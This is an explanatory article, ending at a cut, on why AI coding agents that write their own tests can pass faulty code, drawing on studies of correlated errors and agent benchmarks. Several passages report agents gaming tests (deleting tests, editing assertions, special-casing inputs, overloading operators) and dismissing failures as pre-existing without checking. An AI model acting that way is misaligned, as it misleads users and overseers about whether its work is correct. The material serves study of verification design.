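# Separating test writing from code writing among AI coding agents

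## Why the author of the code may be the wrong author of its tests

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands, and repeats these steps until it judges a programming task finished. Coding agents often also write tests, which are short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. An agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in both, so that a faulty program passes every test. Designers have tried to prevent this by having a second agent write the tests, hiding the tests from the first agent, and locking test files against edits.

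The implementer is the agent that writes or repairs the program, and the test author is the agent that writes the tests. When one agent does both in the same session, its tests are self-written.

### Where the expected answer comes from

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, divides a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the program's output, and the oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. The first three are usually easy to set up. The oracle is harder because judging whether the output is correct requires some source of authority other than the program.

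Suppose the task reads: "Write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers." In a list of odd length, the median is the middle value after sorting. A list of even length has two middle values, and the usual convention takes their mean, so the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5. An implementer that takes the lower middle value instead might write this program and this test:

```python
def median(xs):
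    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[(len(xs) - 1) // 2]

def test_median():
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
    assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2
```

Both assertions pass, but the expected value in the last line, 2, is wrong. A reader who had seen only the task sentence would most likely assert 2.5, and the program would fail.

Still, 2 is not an absurd answer. Python's standard library has a separate function, `median_low`, that returns the lower middle value for people who need a result that occurs in their data. The program solves a related task, and only the wording of the request, or the person who made it, can settle which task was meant. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) defines an oracle as the expected result of a given test on a given version of a program, and deliberately leaves open how anyone determines it. The paper considers it unreasonable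 to assume, as much of the literature does, that each system has a single true oracle, because software engineering is partly a social process and engineers' oracles may differ.

### Tests as a stop signal

Agents use tests to decide when to stop. An agent usually writes code, runs the tests, repairs the code based on any failures and runs the tests again. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe agents that iterate until every visible check succeeds and then report the change as ready. Visible tests are those the coding agent can read or run while it works, including tests it wrote itself.

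Sion and April write S for the written specification, P for the program, and Ŝ for the implementer's own reading of S. The implementer derives both P and a set of tests from Ŝ, then revises until P passes those tests and any visible tests that came with the task. No step compares P with S itself. Tests sample only a small part of the possible inputs, so far more programs pass them than satisfy S. For example, a function that ignores its argument and always returns 2 would pass both assertions above.

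### Three ways a passing test can mislead

An agent can work to satisfy the tests instead of the task. Suppose somebody else had supplied the correct assertion, `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5`. An implementer whose program returns 2 could fix the even-length case properly. It could also add a line that returns 2.5 for exactly that list, or open the test file and change 2.5 to 2. All three end the loop. Sion and April cite studies in which agents memorised test inputs, deleted tests, or overloaded operators (changed what a symbol such as `==` does). They measure the damage as an evaluation gap:

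gap = Pr[P passes the visible tests] − Pr[P passes the hidden tests]

Hidden tests are run on the implementer's finished work, and the implementer never sees them. Here they come from the same specification as the visible tests. If 90 of 100 programs pass the visible tests and 70 pass the hidden ones, the gap is 20 percentage points. This measure depends on the quality of the hidden tests. If they require something the specification leaves open, the gap grows through no fault of the implementer.

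Even when an agent is under no pressure to make its tests pass, its code and tests can agree because both rest on the same misreading of the task. In the median example, the agent applied the same wrong idea of a median to both. Rerunning the tests would not expose the error, and neither would adding tests whose expected values came from the same misreading. For example, the assertion `median([10, 20]) == 10` would also pass. Sion and April class this as a correlated failure, a term that goes back to experiments in which separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs.

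Self-written tests can also mislead when the code is right. Suppose the implementer reads the task correctly and returns the mean of the two middle values:

```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    n = len(xs)
    return (xs[(n - 1) // 2] + xs[n // 2]) / 2
```

Suppose also that its only test is `median([3, 1, 2]) == 2`. Months later, a person or agent changes the final `/` to `//`, which in Python divides and rounds down. The median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 becomes 2 instead of 2.5, but the test still passes because either operator gives the same result for an odd-length list of whole numbers. The missing even-length case did no harm when the agent wrote the code, but it left later changes untested. As Sion and April observe, the agent chooses what to test with the same attention that missed the case.

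Researchers look for such holes with mutants, which are copies of a program that each contain one small deliberate fault. The version with `//` is a typical mutant. If no test fails on it, the tests don't check that line well enough.

Sion and April's own trial used three small Python services with precise specifications, and the only one of these failures to appear was unchecked cases. Every finished program was correct, but the implementer's tests did not exercise all of the program's behaviour. Sion and April suggest that a strong model and a clear specification may have prevented the other failures, which earlier work had reported on larger tasks. How often each failure occurs therefore depends on the model and the task, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

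### The measures and what each is for

Six measures recur in the designs that try to prevent these failures. A system can adopt any one of them without the others.

| Measure | What changes | Failure it mainly targets | What can still go wrong with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role separation | Two agents with different instructions write the code and the tests | Unchecked cases | The test author reads the code and copies its answer, 2 |
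| Context separation | The test author does not see the implementer's conversation, reasoning or code | Shared misreading | Both agents misread the task sentence in the same way |
| Writing tests first | The tests exist before the code does | Tests that merely record what the code does | One agent holds the wrong idea from the start and asserts 2 anyway |
| Hidden tests | The implementer never sees the tests | Working to satisfy the tests | The hidden tests themselves expect 2 |
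| Locked tests | The implementer can read the tests but cannot change them | Editing or deleting tests to make them pass | The implementer adds a special case for the list [1, 2, 3, 4] |
| Model separation | The two roles run on different underlying models | Misreadings that come from one model's training | Both models learned the same habit, or the second is a weaker tester |

Role separation is the easiest of these to overrate. AgentCoder, for instance, assigns test design to a separate agent, but a new name and new instructions do not by themselves remove a misreading. Sion and April argue that a second agent reduces the correlation only if it does not inherit the implementer's interpretation, which it could pick up from the implementer's code, explanations or tests. They add that even when the agents have separate contexts, part of the correlation may remain if both use the same model.

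Most designs combine several measures. In the framework that Sion and April propose, a separate verifier starts in a fresh context with the specification and the program's public interface (the names of its functions and the inputs they take), but not the code behind it. The verifier writes its tests and freezes them before it reads the program. The implementer never receives the tests. When a test fails, the implementer gets a counterexample. For a median function, this could be a message that the list [1, 2, 3, 4] produced 2, along with the requirement this violates. Because such a system combines separate roles, separate contexts, frozen tests and hidden tests, beating a lone agent would not show which of them helped. Extra computation alone might explain the gain, so careful studies include an equal-compute baseline, which is a single agent allowed as many tokens, calls or attempts as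 the whole multi-agent system.

Some of the measures also conflict. A test author that never sees the code cannot target its particular branches, so Sion and April add a later phase in which the verifier may read the program but not change it. The verifier generates mutants, finds those that survive the frozen tests, and writes more tests to expose them. Because the original tests are already frozen, the verifier has committed to its assertion of 2.5 before it sees how the implementer handled even-length lists.

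Separating the test author from the implementer also has a drawback. Suppose the user had told the implementer in conversation that the result must always be a number from the list. The lower middle value is then right, and a test author that saw only the original sentence would write a test that fails correct code. If the test is also locked, the implementer has to break a correct program, cheat, or report that the test is mistaken. Sion and April let the implementer reject a counterexample that contradicts the specification, which works when the requirement is written down but not when it exists only in a conversation that one of the two agents has never seen.

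### An older rule for human programmers

In *The Art of Software Testing*, first published in 1979, Glenford Myers advised programmers to avoid testing their own programs. Lecture slides in the University of Auckland's *Myers' testing principles* (2015) quote his reasons. Most programmers cannot bring themselves to switch from building a program to trying to expose its errors, and a programmer who has misunderstood the specification is likely to carry the misunderstanding into the tests. It is unclear whether the first reason applies to language models, but the second does, as the median example shows. Myers also wanted the tester to fix the expected output in advance, because otherwise a plausible but wrong result is likely to pass for a correct one, according to the extract in O'Reilly's *Software Testing Principles*. An agent breaks this rule if it runs its program, sees 2 and pastes 2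 into the assertion.

Myers allowed exceptions to the rule. According to Purdue University's *The Art of Software Testing*, the third edition adds the words "whenever possible", and he thought the original programmer could debug the code more efficiently. The Register's *Rules of Thumb (sometimes) considered harmful* (2005) accepted his point about misunderstandings but warned that if programmers stop testing altogether, the separate testers spend their time on silly errors and run out of it before they reach the complicated ones. Sion and April keep both points by treating the implementer's tests as development tools that are not, on their own, evidence for release. The Auckland slides raise two further questions that apply unchanged to agents. One is whether some test cases should be secret, since an unexpected input stops being unexpected once the programmer has seen it. The other is how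 likely an independent third party is to know what the stakeholder wants.

Safety-critical industries turned the advice into rules. Aviation regulators accept DO-178C as guidance for certifying airborne software. A Chinese blog post, *RTCA DO-178C 机载系统和设备认证中的软件注意事项*, reproduces the relevant passage in English. Where DO-178C requires independence, the person who creates test cases from a set of low-level requirements (those detailed enough to code from) should not be the person who wrote the source code from them. It does not require this for every check. *Aviation Software*, an article by LDRA, which sells testing tools, notes that an annex marks the objectives that require independence, and that the demands rise with the harm a failure could cause.

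IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification and validation, treats independence as a matter of degree. An annex to the 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) divides it into three kinds; a newer edition has since been published (IEEE, 2025). Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation chooses what to test and reports its findings without needing the developers' approval. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget. Sion and April adapt all three to agents. In their version, the verifier works in its own context and perhaps on its own model, the implementer's loop does not start, configure or stop it, and its objective does not depend on the implementer's success.

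Separating testers from developers has had a drawback in human organisations too. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a National Academies report on Space Shuttle software, describes the US Air Force's experience. Independent teams found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but the further a team was from the daily work, the longer its findings took to reach the developers.

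The closest precedent for a pair of coding agents is what IEEE calls an internal arrangement, in which a company checks its own software, preferably with staff who did not work on it directly. IEEE considers technical independence compromised here because the checkers may make the same assumptions as the developers and miss the same errors. Two agents running on the same model are in much the same position, even when neither can see the other's work, because they share training data and any tendencies that come from it.

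## What independence can buy in theory when both agents are the same model

Two agents that run on the same model can still make different mistakes, because the model's answers vary between runs and the agents may have read different things. How much a separate test author helps depends on how often it repeats the implementer's mistake. A small probability model, using illustrative numbers rather than measurements, shows the effect of that rate and which other quantities matter.

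### How much wrong code gets through

Suppose an implementer attempts 1,000 tasks and writes a wrong program for 200 of them, an error rate p of 0.2. Half of the wrong programs (m = 0.5) come from misreading the task, such as taking the lower middle value as the median. The other half contain slips, such as a loop that stops one item early. The test author repeats the implementer's misreading with probability r, in which case the wrong program passes the tests. If the test author does not share an error, the tests catch it with probability d, here 0.6.

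An implementer that writes its own tests has an r close to 1. Its tests catch 60 of the 100 slips and none of the 100 misreadings, so 140 wrong programs pass. A separate test author with an r of 0.5 repeats 50 of the misreadings. Its tests catch 30 of the other 50, and 110 wrong programs pass. With an r of 0, the number falls to 80. In general, the chance that a task ends with a wrong program that passes its tests is

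p[(1 − m)(1 − d) + m(r + (1 − r)(1 − d))]

which simplifies to p[(1 − d) + mrd]. Only the term mrd contains r, so complete independence removes at most pmd, or 60 of the 140 wrong programs. The other 80 pass because the tests are too weak to catch them, whoever wrote them.

| Test author | r | d | Wrong programs that pass, per 1,000 tasks | Wrong programs as a share of all that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
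| The implementer | 1 | 0.6 | 140 | 14.9% |
| Separate, repeats half the misreadings | 0.5 | 0.6 | 110 | 12.1% |
| Separate, repeats none | 0 | 0.6 | 80 | 9.1% |
| Separate, repeats half, writes stronger tests | 0.5 | 0.8 | 80 | 9.1% |
| Separate, repeats none, writes weaker tests | 0 | 0.3 | 140 | 14.9% |

Stronger tests can therefore make up for some dependence, and a fully independent test author that is half as good at catching errors offers no advantage over the implementer. But if r is 1, even tests that catch every slip miss all 100 misreadings.

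### When a separate test author does harm

A separate test author can also misread a task that the implementer understood, or not know about a requirement that the user mentioned only to the implementer. Let f be the chance that the tests reject a correct program. For self-written tests, f is roughly 0, because the code and the tests come from the same reading of the task. If a separate test author has an r of 0.5 and an f of 0.05, it catches 30 more wrong programs than the implementer, but it also rejects 40 of the 800 correct ones.

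The damage depends on what the implementer does next. Suppose it successfully repairs a share g of the wrong programs that the tests expose, and breaks a share b of the correct programs that wrong tests reject. The separate test author then leaves fewer correct programs than self-written tests would when

f > [pmd(1 − r) / (1 − p)] × (g / b)

If g and b are equal and r is 0.5, the limit is 3.75%, so a separate test author that rejects more correct programs than that does more harm than good. The limit falls as the implementer improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct programs to break. If the implementer's error rate is 0.05 instead of 0.2, the limit drops to about 0.8%. An implementer that can dispute a wrong test breaks fewer correct programs, which lowers b and raises the limit.

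Each of the measures acts on different terms:

- **Context separation** mainly lowers r. It can raise f, since it hides useful facts along with errors, and it can lower d, since the test author cannot aim at particular branches of the code.
- **Role separation** may raise d if the test author has instructions to look for edge cases. It does little to r if the test author reads the code.
- **Writing tests first** stops the author from copying the program's output into the assertions, but r stays near 1 if one agent writes both.
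- **Model separation** can lower r further. Its effect on d and f depends on how good a tester the other model is.
- **Hidden and locked tests** leave r alone and protect d, which would fall to 0 if the implementer changed every failing assertion. Locking can also raise b, because the implementer can no longer correct a wrong test.

A clearer task description may do more than any of these. If it cuts the misreadings from 100 to 50, then 90 wrong programs pass the implementer's own tests, 40 with slips and 50 with misreadings. That is fewer than the 110 that pass when a separate test author with an r of 0.5 works from the original description. A clearer description should also lower f.

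### Why a second agent repeats a misreading

A test author that reads the implementer's code may adopt the implementer's misreading of the task. Writing the tests in a fresh session that receives only the task sentence removes this cause of shared errors.

Using a separate session for each agent does not remove errors that come from training. If a model has learned a wrong convention, or tends to forget empty lists, it brings that tendency to every session. A fresh session may avoid a weak tendency but will nearly always repeat a strong one. A different model may not have the tendency, unless both models learned it from similar data.

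When a task is ambiguous, as in the request for a median, even a different model or a person writing the tests could misread it the same way the implementer did. If the test writer and the implementer read it differently, the disagreement is useful only when somebody who knows the intended behaviour can settle it. Otherwise the implementer may change correct code to satisfy a wrong test.

These causes put different limits on r. Suppose 40 of the 100 misreadings come from shared context, 30 from training and 30 from ambiguity. Using a fresh session that removes only the context errors gives an r of 0.6, and 116 wrong programs pass. Using a different model that also avoids every training error gives an r of 0.3, and 98 pass. The 30 ambiguous cases remain until somebody clarifies the task.

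### Programs written separately that fail together

Long before language models, engineers asked whether separate authors make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The large gain in reliability that the method promises depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

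Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data and 15 geometric conditions whether to launch an interceptor missile. After every version had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran them all on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Six versions never failed, and the rest gave correct results on more than 99% of inputs.

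If the versions failed independently, their individual failure rates would determine how often two or more failed on the same input. That probability would be 1 minus the chance that none fails, which is the product of their success rates, and minus the chance that exactly one fails. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that independence would produce about 126 shared failures in a million inputs, but they observed 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

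About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer at limited numerical precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson had corrected the specification with help from an earlier experiment, and they judged that none of the shared faults came from ambiguity in it. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, of misstating what the experiment had done.

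Programs written by separate authors can fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 10 inputs in every 100 are hard, and each program fails on a random half of the hard ones and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 5% of inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together on 0.25% of them, but they fail together on 2.5%, ten times as often. The same can happen to an implementer and a test author that have never seen each other's work.

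*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents in place of students. It used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent system (such as Claude Code or Codex), model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million further inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if the programs had failed independently.

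Changing the agent system removed only a little of this overlap. Among pairs where both programs had some failures, 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different systems. The comparison is loose because programs from the same system could come from different models. Ron and colleagues also ran each combination only once, so the experiment does not show how often a single model repeats its own mistake.

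Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, though their fault analysis points more to difficulty. They attribute failures to ambiguity in only two of the 15 conditions, where two ways of comparing angles gave different answers near a threshold. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, while a circle of radius 5 is enough. A test author on the same model could easily use the same wrong formula for its expected values, even in a fresh session.

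Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. Voting could not help when two of the three programs made the same mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. With only an implementer and a test author, there is no majority when they disagree, so something else has to settle which is wrong.

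### How often language models share errors

The closest evidence on two agents running the same model comes from sampling one model repeatedly on the same task. The samples do not see one another, so any overlap between them persists despite their separate contexts.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, compared the behaviour of such samples. If only one output is correct for a given input, and two programs for the same task give different outputs, at least one program must be wrong. The chance of disagreement is therefore at most twice the chance that a single program is wrong. It can be much lower, because two programs that are wrong in the same way never disagree.

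When GPT-4o wrote two programs for each task, disagreement between them exposed only 40% of the tasks with an error on one benchmark of short Python problems and 33% on another. Ten programs exposed about 70% of such tasks, and fifty exposed about 82%. In the remaining tasks, all the programs made the same error on the inputs tried. With ten programs, raising the model's randomness setting from 0.2 to 1 increased the share exposed from 54% to 81% on one benchmark and from 56% to 76% on the other.

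These figures are indirect evidence that r can be high for a fresh session on the same model. They include slips as well as misreadings, and a model that writes a faulty program might still work out the right expected value for a small test. Some of the agreement may also come from unclear task descriptions, as Valentin and colleagues acknowledge.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems. The problems had precise specifications and a single correct behaviour, which largely excluded ambiguity. The researchers then simulated majority votes among the programs. Groups of three programs from one model achieved 27% of the gain that independent failures would have produced, and groups from different models achieved 44%.

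Changing the prompt style made little difference. Groups of programs written from the same style of prompt achieved 41% of the possible gain, and groups from mixed styles achieved 44%. This suggests that role separation alone may do little for r, although the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning or unconventional solutions and never for tests. Overlap was also greater on edge cases, where a good test author is most useful. The twelve models did not include the largest available, and the stronger models in the sample had more distinctive failures.

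*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. The pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on a leaderboard with 71 models, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on one with 349 models, compared with 13% by chance. With other features held equal, models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one. By this measure, changing provider would remove a small part of the overlap.

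This agreement rate covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it is not r. Estimating r also requires knowing how often the second model errs on questions the first got wrong. If it erred on 50% of them, an agreement rate of 60% would give an r of 0.3.

Raw agreement can also mislead because accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. If two models each answer 90% of two-choice questions correctly and err independently, they agree 82% of the time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the expected agreement and divide by the most that could remain:

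similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models in the example agreed 91% of the time, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. Kim and colleagues found the same trend, but in the contest-problem study the stronger models made less similar mistakes.

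Less wrong code can get through as models improve, even if their errors become more similar. If p falls from 0.2 to 0.05 while r rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the number of wrong programs that pass falls from 110 to about 34 per 1,000 tasks. However, a second agent catches a smaller percentage of the remaining errors because a larger percentage of them are shared.

Goel and colleagues also asked models to judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without showing the judges the right answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this held after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a more accurate Llama model 67%. A test author that shares the implementer's misreading makes a similar error when it accepts the wrong output. This is a correlation, though, and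 Goel and colleagues could not make a model less similar to another without changing its ability.

Models from different providers also make overlapping errors outside programming. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, less than the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. For code, *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) identifies 114 benchmark tasks that models consistently failed. Some were so ambiguous that failing them did not necessarily reveal a weakness in the models, and changing the model is least likely to fix errors of this kind.

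### The argument against checking within one model family

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) argues that an AI reviewer adds little if it belongs to the same model family as the code's author and has no external specification. Both agents reason from the same code and share training data and objectives, so their errors are correlated, and the chance that both miss a fault approaches the chance that one alone would miss it. A reviewer from another family is more independent, but without a specification it still cannot determine what the user intended.

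In the probability model, the extreme version of this argument sets r to 1, which describes misreadings better than slips. A reviewer that only reads code may overlook a loop that stops early, but a test runs the code, so a simple example can reveal the slip even when one model wrote both. A separate test author also usually has the task description, so it has some reference outside the code. The argument is strongest when that description is vague. The repeated samples from GPT-4o also suggest that setting r to 1 is too extreme, since they often shared an error, but not always.

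Zietsman's own small trials support a limited version of the claim. Each trial used five Python functions with one planted fault apiece, and reviewers examined each function five times without a specification. Claude found all five textbook faults, such as an off-by-one error, in every run, although the code came from the same model family. It was less reliable on specialised conventions. It never noticed that a function interpolated interest rates contrary to market practice, and it missed a fault in a company-valuation rule once in five runs.

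Another trial included reviewers from different model families. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini found the fault in all five runs, while Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Amazon Q never did. Claude stated the swapped values as the correct rule. This looks like an error learned in training, which a different model can catch if the developer happens to choose the right one. All four reviewers missed a rule that forbids certain medical codes as a patient's main diagnosis.

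These trials were too small to estimate r, and they used faults designed to test the argument instead of ones found in ordinary code. The reviewers also read code instead of writing tests. Executable examples of the required behaviour, written beforehand to target the planted faults, caught all of them. They caught the diagnosis error because the example included the rule that all four models had missed.

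## How much a passing self-written test tells us

A passing test is evidence of correct code only if correct code passes it more often than wrong code does. Two 2026 benchmarks let us measure that difference, because the agents test their own code and the researchers then run hidden tests on it.

### Passing runs compared with hidden tests

In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build 73 software features, each in two to ten stages. At every stage the agent received a written specification, extended its own earlier code and tested as it saw fit. Hidden tests then checked the new behaviour, but the agent never learned the result and went on to the next stage either way.

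In 73.8% of stages, the agent's last test run before it stopped had passed. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% of all stages. When the last run failed, 45.2% of stages passed the hidden tests. These figures imply that the last run passed in about 77% of stages with correct code and about 70% of stages with faulty code. The strongest agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, passed the hidden tests 68.6% of the time after a passing run and 68.1% after a failing one. The last run could include tests already in the repository, so the figures cover all of an agent's checking, not only the tests it wrote.

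Comparing all passing runs with all failing runs can mislead, because a hard stage may produce both failing runs and wrong code. Wang and colleagues therefore compared agents on the same stage of the same feature, using the 161 stages in which at least one agent finished on a passing run and at least one on a failing run. For each stage, they calculated the share of each group that passed the hidden tests, then averaged those shares across stages, counting every stage equally. The averages were 52.9% for agents that finished on a passing run and 47.9% for those that finished on a failing run.

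This comparison rules out stage difficulty as an explanation, but not differences between agents. A stronger agent may finish on passing runs more often and also write better code, and each agent was building on its own earlier work. The five-point gap is also a rough estimate. Only 367 stages in the whole study ended on a failing run, so the failing group averaged at most 2.3 agents per stage.

When the agent's last run of its own tests passed, the code passed the hidden tests in 71.3% of stages that followed a successful stage, but in only 24.5% of those that followed a failed one. Most of that drop comes from the inherited faulty code, since the rates for all stages, whatever the agent's own tests showed, were 70.2% and 22.6%. A passing run therefore raised the chance of correct code by only one or two points. It also did little to expose the inherited fault, which the agent never noticed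 in 94.9% of stages that followed a failure.

Failing runs had little effect on the agents either. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing run, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its change or had existed before. It had checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those stages. Some of the dismissals were probably right, since nearly half of these stages passed the hidden tests.

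Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that a passing run was a similarly weak sign of correct code on smaller tasks. They turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. Ten agents handled each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code left by the previous request. The agents ran tests before 97% of their 55,487 submissions. Overall, 8.6% of submissions failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.3% of those that followed a passing run. Since 59% of the failures followed a passing run, the failure rate without one must have been about 9%. Most submissions that passed the agent's own tests were correct, but mainly because most submissions were correct overall.

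### Why faulty code passes its author's tests

One possible explanation is that agents test too few of the requirements. Wang and colleagues used language models to label whether an agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion in the specification, and they did in 68.4% of stages. Among agents compared on the same stage, 50.4% of those that had checked every criterion passed the hidden tests, against 38.5% of those that had checked only some. This difference is larger than the one associated with getting a passing result, although agents that check every criterion may simply be better programmers. One researcher's blind labels agreed with the models' labels in 89.4% of sampled stages.

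In 239 stages, the agent started from sound code, checked every criterion and finished on a passing run, but its code still failed the hidden tests. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these failures, and a missed case or partial implementation caused 24.3%. One of the researchers examined 60 of these stages to see whether the hidden tests demanded something the specification never mentioned. In 34 of them, a specification explicitly stated the first expectation that the code failed to meet. In the other 26, the expectation followed from the specifications or the existing code. For most of the 239 stages, then, the agent had tested the right requirement with the wrong expected result, or with cases that missed the fault. The labels do not separate misreadings shared by the code and its tests from slips, so they do not directly show how often an agent repeats its misreading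 in its tests.

Some of the errors were much simpler than a misunderstood requirement. In 236 of the 1,304 stages that failed, the hidden tests did not compile. Agents caused 228 of those cases, and 61.4% of these were mismatches such as missing names or wrong parameter types. About three quarters of the missing names appeared in the current specification or an earlier one. An agent that was asked for a function called `median` but wrote one called `get_median` would call `get_median` in its own test, and the test would pass.

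Agents also tend to test the new behaviour and overlook the old. Cuadron and Gupta looked at the first failure in each chain, when all the earlier work was still correct. In 38.5% of these cases, the new feature worked and the agent had broken only existing behaviour. For example, one request asked GPT-5.6 to add three decorators (markers that attach extra behaviour to a function) to a library for building command-line programs. Two of them each had to register a command when used alone. The next request, in a fresh conversation that did not mention this requirement, asked for the decorators to work in combination. The agent saw in the project's history that they were new, concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve and redesigned them. All 41 visible tests for that part of the library passed, as did the hidden test for the new request, but two hidden tests from the previous request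 failed.

A test can also pass because it checks very little. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, counted the statements in test files that five models wrote while repairing real software. All five wrote more statements that print a value than assertions. On tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 of these prints and 5 assertions. The line `print(median([1, 2, 3, 4]))` displays 2 without failing, so the agent catches the error only if it reads the output and knows that it should be 2.5. Prints can still help an agent find out how a program behaves, but they don't make a test fail when a later change breaks the code.

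The same weakness appears in work that agents submit to real projects. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) analyses 103,976 changes to test code from 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes) that agents wrote for 2,807 public repositories. It sorts the tests into eight categories, which range from tests with no assertions, through tests that only check that the code runs, to tests that check specific outputs or behaviour. A test at the lower end would pass whether `median` returned 2 or 2.5.

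### Tests written from the specification alone

If seeing the code leads a test author to copy its mistakes, an obvious remedy is to write the tests from the specification alone. Cuadron and Gupta tried this with four models, each of which wrote eight test suites for one request in each repository. The researchers ran the suites on the developers' correct program and on wrong programs the same model had written for that request. This resembles having a separate test author that runs on the implementer's model but never sees the implementer's work.

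| Model that wrote the tests | Suites that accepted the correct program | Suites that rejected wrong programs (95% interval) | Repositories with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% (1.0–28.9) | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% (42.5–92.7) | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% (23.3–78.3) | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% (67.0–97.5) | 20 |

Both error rates matter because it is easy to improve either one by making the other worse. A suite containing only `assert False` would reject every program, wrong or correct, and an empty suite would accept every program. By the point estimates, the suites by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 rejected the correct program more often than they rejected wrong ones, but this comparison is uncertain because the rejection rates for wrong programs come from only a few repositories and have very wide intervals. The acceptance rates for correct programs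 are more certain, and even the best of the four models wrote suites that rejected correct code 44% of the time.

If an implementer gets 200 of 1,000 programs wrong, as in the earlier probability model, then at GLM-5.2's rates its suites would reject 167 of the wrong programs and 462 of the 800 correct ones. Only about a quarter of the rejected programs would be wrong. At GPT-5.6's rates, that share falls to about 15%. An implementer that trusted every rejection would spend most of its repairs on code that already worked. In the probability model, the break-even point was rejecting about 4% of correct programs, assuming repairs and breakages were equally likely.

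Several things could explain why false rejections are this high. A suite fails if any one of its tests fails, so small error rates add up. If each test in a suite of 20 were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 36% of suites would accept a correct program. Between 11% and 24% of the suites could not run at all, which may account for some of the rejections. The specifications may also contain errors, because language models wrote and audited them and no human had yet reviewed them. Whatever the causes, hiding the code from the test author was not enough to make the tests right.

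*REAgent* (2026) reports a similar problem in software repair. It counts a test of the fault as correct if the test reproduces the fault and passes after the developers' fix. Tests of existing behaviour must pass both before and after the fix. On average, only 12.97% of the tests that a model generated directly met this standard. REAgent's method, which generates tests in several rounds, reached between 23.44% and 46.41%. Its results also suggest that imperfect tests can improve repairs, since running a wrong test may still reveal something useful about the program.

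An agent can also trust a wrong test and damage good code. In one of Cuadron and Gupta's chains, two requests had removed the colon between a name and an opening brace in a text format. The project's older visible tests still required the colon. When Fable 5 later received an unrelated request about lists, it ran those tests, saw two fail and put the colon back. All the visible tests then passed, but two hidden tests from the earlier requests failed. Nine other models completed the same request on their first attempt without this mistake.

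Seeing accurate tests can help a model. Two models scored 4 to 5 points higher on their next request when the developers' tests for earlier requests were visible in the repository.

### Asking for more tests, or fewer

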